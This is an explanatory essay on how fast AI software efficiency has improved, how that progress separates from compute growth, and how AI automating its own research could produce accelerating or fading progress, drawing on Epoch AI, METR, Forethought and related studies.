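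Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. If a model improves on the tests but not in ordinary use, its software looks more efficient than it is. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates of progress, because models that do well on tests usually improve at other tasks too. Magic tried to avoid the problem by testing on code from its own and other start-ups' private collections, and by removing any document that overlapped with its training data.

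Post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, could distort the results in either direction. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study leaves it out, and so misses the roughly tenfold gain that reasoning models brought on some tests. Later studies use the scores of finished models, so they include some of these gains, but they rarely have data on how much compute the post-training took. If a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining and a researcher counts only the pretraining, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

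*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more serious objection to the augmented scaling law. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Magic's lead over DeepSeek is an extreme counterexample. Such differences do more than add noise, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

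Suppose a company with excellent methods collects little data because it can beat its rivals without more, while a company with poor methods makes up for them with an enormous dataset. Their models may end up with similar losses. A researcher who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that extra data hardly helps. The estimate of β will be too low and, because the method divides by β, software progress will look too fast. The bias goes the other way if the companies with the best methods also have the most data.

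Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with the true rate of progress set at 45 per cent a year. The formula gave 93 per cent when good methods were paired with small datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 per cent when they were paired with large ones (a correlation of 0.5). The exact figures depend on how much the simulated developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

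Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is biased upwards. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, this gap would make their growth rate about nine times too high, and a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Even so, Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

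This problem is much less damaging to the claim that software has improved quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the benefit of compute within families that share the same methods, so differences between companies can't distort their estimate in this way. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 involves two models with similar compute, and Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks themselves. All three point to considerable progress, though they have other weaknesses. Whitfill suggests avoiding this problem by running experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random.

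### Software's share of progress

Converting these rates into a share takes one more number, the growth of compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, a little slower than the fivefold trend for the largest language models. If software efficiency grows s times a year, its share of the growth in effective compute is

ln s / (ln s + ln 4).

If software improves twofold a year, its share of progress is 0.69 / (0.69 + 1.39), or 33 per cent. At ten times a year the share is 62 per cent, and at 50 times it is 74 per cent. Ho's 80 per cent range therefore includes both the case where compute accounts for two thirds of progress and the case where software accounts for three quarters. The two contribute equally if software also improves fourfold a year.

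| Estimate | Software gain per year | Software's share | Share across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 40% | 23–59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 42% | 30–57% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 56% | 0–74% |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | 62% | 33–74% |

If Whitfill's ninefold correction were right and software improved by only 13 per cent a year, software's share would fall to about 8 per cent. Faster growth in compute also lowers software's share, but only slightly. Under Ho's best guess, the share falls from 62 to 59 per cent if compute grows fivefold.

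Forecasters who choose a single figure mostly choose one near the middle. Eli Lifland put software's share at 55 per cent, based on a gain of 6.3 times a year. He reported that Ho's informal estimate was about 50 per cent, compared with 35 per cent on Epoch AI's website. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses what it calls a conservative figure of ten times a year for effective compute as a whole. If compute contributes a factor of four, software contributes the remaining factor of 2.5, or 40 per cent.

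An even split between compute and software is probably the best working assumption. The central estimates run from 40 to 62 per cent, and the errors in each are larger than the differences between them. Claims that AI progress comes mostly from compute, or mostly from software, depend on a choice of method that the data can't yet justify.

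## Where the measured software gains come from

If software efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would have grown almost a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who gave the tenfold rate as a best guess, finds that total hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and it has newer methods for attention and word order, but these changes hardly seem enough to explain such a large gain. Better training data could account for much of it, as could a few older scale-dependent inventions, which save more as the compute budget grows. Because of these inventions, measured efficiency rises with compute budgets even in years when nobody invents anything new.

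### What small experiments find

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and a better-placed normalization step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) each reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.4, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.2. Changes to the learning-rate schedule reduced it by less than 5 per cent.

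The savings also overlapped. Measured separately, four changes made since 2017 should have saved a combined factor of 3.4, but undoing all four at once made a difference of a factor of only 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributes. Even with estimates from other papers added, the total saving was less than a hundredfold.

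Two other changes saved more compute at larger scales. One was the move to the transformer from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size set of numbers, while a transformer has direct access to all earlier tokens. Transformers trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP matched LSTMs that had used 6.3 times as much. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving was 26-fold.

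The other was a better way to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. For a hundred times the compute, their formulas give a model 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow equally, which means tenfold each for the same increase in compute, and trained Chinchilla this way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without training any models, that the two rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that the older rule wastes about nine tenths of the compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

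They set the 2025 compute budget at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the trend for notable models, though the largest runs use far more. Extending their results to that scale gave a total gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla rule almost 10, mixture-of-experts about 2 and everything else about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91 per cent of the gain.

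### How scaling alone registers as software progress

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each design. With a floor of 1.9 on the loss, the laws are

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines, and the transformer's is steeper. Let K be the compute that an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives

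39.7 × K^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093),

so K grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39.

Suppose a developer trains a transformer, then trains another with the same methods and ten times the compute. An LSTM would need 10^1.39, or about 24 times, as much compute to improve by the same amount. Someone who measures progress in LSTM compute will therefore find that effective compute has grown 24-fold while physical compute has grown tenfold, and will credit the remaining factor of 2.4 to better software, even though the software has not changed. If the two lines had the same slope, the exponent would be 1 and this measure would show no software progress.

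The apparent gain, K/C, becomes very large as budgets grow:

| Transformer's compute (C) | LSTM compute needed to match it (K) | Apparent software gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220× |
| 10²¹ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1,300× |
| 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8,000× |

The measured rate of software progress can depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

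Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares the total gain of 21,400-fold with the 155-fold gain the same inventions give if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the smaller gain still comes from the switch to transformers. Forethought also thinks that mixture-of-experts is more scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Two other studies estimate the saving from mixture-of-experts, one at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. They disagree about the size, but both find that the saving grows with compute.

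### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

All of these large totals come from tiny models. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight old Nvidia V100 chips. The runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less for LSTMs. The figures for 10²³ FLOP therefore assume that both lines stay straight over another five powers of ten, which Ho considers a heroic assumption.

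Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the slopes. A revised version of the paper lowers the estimated gain up to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. It also reports that the gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes were up to a quarter smaller or larger, with the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at their measured values.

The LSTM's slope is probably less reliable than the transformer's, because researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers well and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a standard setting in older LSTMs, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If changing some other setting made the LSTM's slope steeper, much of the gain at large scale would disappear. An earlier study of speech models found a steeper slope for transformers, but another that included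 LSTM-transformer hybrids found little difference in slope between designs.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that one cannot simply multiply software efficiency by compute. That seems right for small models, because the gain varies, rising from 6 to 26. The size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain, but the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of it under every assumption Gundlach and colleagues tried.

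A direct test at 10²³ FLOP would require an LSTM run of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the largest known training run. Testing the gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP would require an LSTM run of only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a hundred H100 chips could supply in less than a day at a third of their rated speed. The run would take longer in practice, because LSTMs process tokens in order and run inefficiently on such chips, but it would replace a good part of the extrapolation with a measurement.

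### Better data or better models

Models have sometimes improved a lot while training compute hardly grew, which scale-dependent inventions don't explain well. Ho thinks better data explains it more easily. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much data contributes and how much model design and training methods do. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because the training text varied and comparing losses on a fixed text would have been unfair.

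At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in recipes over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Together they amount to a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year, and data account for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

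This rate is lower than most estimates for the whole field, partly because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The experiment therefore leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, as well as any gains from post-training. The data gain may also be specific to these tests. GPT-2's dataset consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the makers of the 2025 dataset trained a classifier to find documents that improve a model's performance. Text chosen this way could help more with multiple-choice questions than with other work.

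Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered less, arguing that its main value was to make very large training runs possible. As networks grow, training tends to become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and much research has gone into solving these problems. Experiments with small models don't measure this benefit, because small models would have trained successfully without that research.

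The gains from data may also shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2 per cent of the text. Filtering helped when compute was low, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text once they had trained on it long enough. Models of that size even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

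Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all of Common Crawl without a filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, so filtering probably still helps at today's scale. But unlike the transformer's efficiency gain, which grows with compute, the gain from filtering shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. Patel and Han's factor of 12 could therefore be too high for frontier models.

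### Compute spent on other models

Some gains from data depend on compute that developers have already spent on other models, as in distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of BERT, an earlier language model. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, so it looks 33 times as efficient if BERT's own training is left out. Training both models took 103 per cent of the compute used for BERT alone.

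The real saving depends on how many small models developers distil from the large one. If they distil k of them and divide the large model's compute equally among them, each small model takes 0.03 + 1/k times as much compute as the large one. The efficiency gain is about 8 with ten small models and 25 with a hundred, and it approaches 33 only when each small model's share of the large model's compute becomes negligible.

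Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model, raises the same problem. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a model with 3 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Training the small model takes about six, or 1.8 × 10²² FLOP in total. Researchers who record only the small model's training run would therefore leave out about 11 times as much compute as they count, even excluding the compute that trained the larger model.

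Nobody knows how much of the measured progress comes from borrowed compute. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and Ho notes that some studies found very fast progress despite trying to exclude distilled models. Developers also pay people to produce data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. An estimate based only on training compute counts the gains from this data as software progress.

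### Gains at a fixed scale

Software can also improve without any increase in scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments from the same project as *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, on a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5: layer normalization, a better encoding of word order, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so a strict count of FLOP would show a smaller gain.

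Josephson considers this small compared with advances that need a lot of compute, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives, which can save a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. He guesses that these advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain so far. They are also hard to find with small experiments.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress did not slow down as full-scale training runs became rarer. Josephson replies that what leading laboratories call a small experiment may use hundreds of H100 chips. A hundred of them running for a week at a third of their rated speed would perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 2,000 times as much as Patel and Han's largest runs. Researchers running such an experiment would notice an invention that starts to help at 10²¹ FLOP, but academics without that much compute would miss it.

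The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a more detailed record of progress at one scale. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and try to reach a set loss as quickly as possible. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain.

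That would be 6.5 times a year, but much of the gain came from adopting existing ideas. METR classified each record by where its main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun only 1.6, and these factors multiply. METR also cites two estimates that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019, in which the compute needed has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Some of the new ideas work at much larger scale. The large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun.

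These small gains have not run out, and METR (2026) found that their average size has stayed steady. In July, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, whose answers imply that each further 1 per cent cut in training time takes about 16 hours of work. At that rate, one person could halve the training time in about seven months, although the estimates of effort are rough.

People have made most of the progress so far. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, but found them similar to many recent human records. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted five AI contributions by August, still a fairly small share of the total.

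In METR's tests of agents working on their own, those based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Above a budget of about $3,000, however, people were better value, and $3,000 of human work buys little more than a 1 per cent improvement. Newer models do much better. In a test by the company Prime Intellect that counts training steps instead of time, the starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 worked on it for 8.7 days and reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record.

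Larger models may have even more room for improvement at a fixed budget, as the 50-fold advantage of Magic over DeepSeek suggests. Rival developers in 2026 all had access to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so those can't explain the difference.

### How far hardware and software can be separated

In the earlier example, developers move from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10²³. On the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 10^26.9 FLOP to match that transformer, so effective compute grows by 11.9 orders of magnitude. Scaling up the LSTM alone would have supplied 8 of these, and switching to a transformer without scaling up would have supplied 0.8. The other 3.1 appear only when developers do both.

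| Source of the gain | Powers of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More compute alone | 8.0 | 67% |
| The transformer alone | 0.8 | 7% |
| Both together | 3.1 | 26% |

Software's share is 7 per cent if the joint part is attributed entirely to compute, and 33 per cent if it is attributed entirely to software. The Shapley value divides the joint part equally, which gives software 20 per cent. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is correct. Better data on past models would make the size of the joint part more certain, but would not settle how to divide it.

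Compute also affects which inventions people find, so some inventions are partly due to hardware. Forethought points out that at today's budgets, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so someone would soon have found the idea if nobody had in 2017. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason seems to work poorly below a certain model size. Without large models, researchers might have tried it and given up.

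At any one scale, researchers can separate software progress from the effect of growing budgets by training models with old and new methods on the same budget. For small models, such comparisons suggest software progress of roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times a year since 2019, not counting post-training. Magic's result suggests that software can sometimes improve much faster than this at a fixed budget. The higher rates in the literature, from about 2.5 to ten times a year, come from a period when budgets were growing quickly, and some unknown part of them was due to that growth. They are a fair guide to the next few years if compute keeps growing, but are probably too high if it stops.

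## How AI that improves its own software could accelerate progress

People did most of the research behind the software gains described so far, and a field can train and hire people only so fast. If AI does the research, every software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers or better ones. Progress could therefore speed up without new hardware, but it could still slow down if good ideas become harder to find faster than the research workforce grows.

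### A model with one parameter

Imagine a company that has a fixed stock of chips and leaves all its software research to AI. Let S be the level of its software, measured by how much research the chips can do in a year. If S doubles, the chips might run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of cleverer ones. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model makes two assumptions, in suitable units:

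S = R^r, and

increase in R per year = S.

The exponent r stands for the returns to software research. It is the number of times S doubles when R doubles.

To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but by then the AI workforce gets through twice as much research in a year. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

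2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, grows exponentially if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
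|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.41× | 0.71× | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. In theory, the company's software would then be infinitely good, but real software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall before then.

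Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses r to judge whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Software can improve a lot even if progress is slowing. In one of their examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Steady exponential growth would be a coincidence, since r would have to equal 1. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might produce steady growth by restricting research when progress seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

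The power law S = R^r is an assumption. One argument for it is that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. Transistors and solar panels have followed similar laws for decades, with costs falling by about the same percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Eth and Davidson admit that most of this support is indirect and that their conclusion could be wrong if the relationship is different.

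### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If both grew exponentially,

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort.

The best data Eth and Davidson found come from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

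More recently, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cited central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. These estimates also come from Epoch AI, so they are not independent confirmation. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

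All of these figures come from a period when chips were getting cheaper and budgets were growing, and most of them measure training efficiency rather than how much research AI can do. Forethought's later paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore adjusts the image recognition figure in five steps.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
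| Post-training improves software as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is the most important. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden judge that the more capable model helps research about as much as two doublings of the number of AI copies, so they double r. They base this judgment partly on small machine-learning experiments and partly on studies of how much more productive skilled people are.

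The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions almost cancel. Without the doubling for capability, it would be 0.6 and the loop would slow down. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate, which ignores gains in capability, is between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which would lower it to between about 0.3 and 0.6. The case for r above 1 therefore relies heavily on smarter AI researchers being worth much more than additional ones.

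The data do little to settle whether r starts above 1. Eth and Davidson earlier chose a range of 0.5 to 2 for r. Davidson and Houlden use 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts the probability that r starts above 1 at about 58 per cent.

### When people still do part of the research

The r model starts when AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, also covers the period before that. It has two production functions, which are rules for turning inputs into an output:

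yearly improvement in software = f(level of software, human labour, AI capability)

AI capability = g(level of software, training compute).

Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The level of software also has a direct effect, usually a bad one, because the easy improvements are gone. With human labour and training compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if software that is 1 per cent better leads to more than 1 per cent more improvement per year. In terms of elasticities, the condition is

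direct effect + (effect of capability on improvement × effect of software on capability) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through capability contributes 0.5. The total is 0.9, so the yearly improvement grows more slowly than software does, and the percentage growth rate falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and the loop's contribution rose to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and the percentage growth rate would rise.

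AI could do every research task and still not meet this condition, as in the case of r = 0.5. It could also meet the condition while people still did some of the work.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion in the strict sense of infinite capability in finite time, either. If software improved as e^(t²), for example, its growth rate would rise forever, but its level would be finite on every date. The r model can't represent this case, since any constant r above 1 leads to infinity in finite time.

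In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that economic models have neglected such intermediate cases and make infinite growth look easier than it is. Infinite growth requires the time for each pass through the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the example with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days and the twentieth takes six hours, but training a frontier model can now take three months or more.

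Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can improve only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses half of the compute and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. They expect such growth spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of the research than others, particularly those where it can easily check results.

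AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at other work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can test a change to a training program and quickly see whether it helps, while advances in biology may require slow and expensive experiments. A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore continue inside AI companies for some time before it had much effect on the economy.

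### Why faster progress in the past raises the estimate

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1.

The return to research corresponds to r. The basic model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the level of software, which means the product of the other two factors is 1.

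One way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both staff and compute for experiments. Assuming that both have tripled every year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. A 1 per cent gain in software efficiency is estimated to add 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point must then raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

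Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey during that period, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high, but even if it is accurate, it implies a productivity gain of only 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the loop of AI improving its own software has not been strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

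This conclusion could change if software has been improving faster than assumed. The same growth in research effort would then have produced more progress, so the return to research would be higher and AI would have to contribute less for the loop to sustain itself. The table keeps the threefold yearly growth in research effort and varies the rate of software progress.

| Software gain per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
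|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 0.58 | 26% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

If software improves tenfold each year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, the required gain is 7 per cent a point, and the 9 per cent that Anthropic's staff reported would already be enough. If it improves 1.9-fold, the top of the range that most comparisons at a fixed training budget suggest, AI would have to be about three times as helpful as the staff reported. The growth of research effort also matters. If effort had only doubled each year, a threefold gain in software would imply a return of 1.6.

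To the extent that growing training budgets produced the higher rates, crediting those gains to research overstates r for a company with a fixed supply of chips. The lower rates measured at a fixed scale are probably a better guide for such a company, although they leave out post-training. Research also requires compute for experiments, and the supply of that compute might limit progress no matter how many AI researchers are working.

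In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine contributors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, described the calibration as a loose first draft. They said the most uncertain part is how AI capability affects the rate of software progress. They listed several things that could make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

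### How far and how fast software could improve

There must be a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware, since no software could make a pocket calculator do the work of a human expert. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how far away that limit will be when AI first automates AI research.

They begin by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime, and they assume that the first AI able to automate research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need 10,000 times less training compute. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they estimate that the gap is a factor of 100 to 1 million.

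Human learning could be improved too. If the scaling laws for language models applied to brains, a person would have far too little experience for the number of synapses in a human brain, and correcting this could bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. People also spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their work, and their teachers and textbooks could be better. AI developers can also use learning rules that evolution couldn't, because brains are made of living tissue. Davidson and Houlden multiply their guesses for these and other gains, then reduce the upper end because some may overlap. This gives another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of six to 16.

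These gains would be much larger than any researchers have measured so far, and many of the individual factors are guesses. If the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is roughly right, the brain shows that training can be much more efficient than it is now. The evidence for gains beyond that is much weaker.

In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, so r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there, after training efficiency has improved by roughly two orders of magnitude. Progress accelerates until that point and slows down afterwards.

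If AI automates research later, the software loop will be weaker, because people will already have found more of the easy improvements. Eth and Davidson therefore think a software explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon. A late takeoff could still start with more copies of the AI because of the hardware overhang, but it would have less room to improve its software.

The speed of the explosion also depends on how much automation initially speeds up research. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This would give a company 900 times as much thinking, but the copies would duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the compute for experiments. Based on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, they assume that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median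 of 8.

The same two problems make later acceleration more gradual. If doubling the AI workforce multiplies the speed of research by only 2^p, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The threshold is still r = 1. But with p = 0.3, their median, and r = 2, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. If the first one takes six months, software needs about five years to become infinitely good on paper, compared with 20 months in the basic model.

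Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing values from these ranges and holding compute constant. They compared the results with recent AI progress from hardware and software combined.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, and another three led to o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Davidson and Houlden think AI could not make 30 years of progress in one year without a completely new approach. Their forecast is also more cautious than *AI 2027*, giving only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median.

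The 60 per cent figure depends less on r than it may seem to. The estimate is based on the assumption that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. With the median eightfold speed-up and no acceleration, one year would bring eight years of software progress, more than the six needed. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 could therefore still expect three years of overall progress within a year. Ten years of progress is much harder to reach and usually requires both a high r and a distant limit.

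Training time makes little difference to these results. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, they could make each run a third as long and still have ten times as much effective compute for the next model. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the probabilities changed by only a few percentage points. Ord's point about the time needed for each cycle of improvement is a problem for the idea of infinite growth, but much less of a problem for the idea of a few years of very fast progress.

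Davidson and Houlden say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers. They also assume that AI companies will not pause to understand or check the systems they are building. Pausing would slow the loop, whatever the value of r.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that these predictions rest on assumptions about growth that nobody has properly supported, and that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence. He also thinks many past periods of rapid growth give reason for doubt. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it then slowed,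 and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion.

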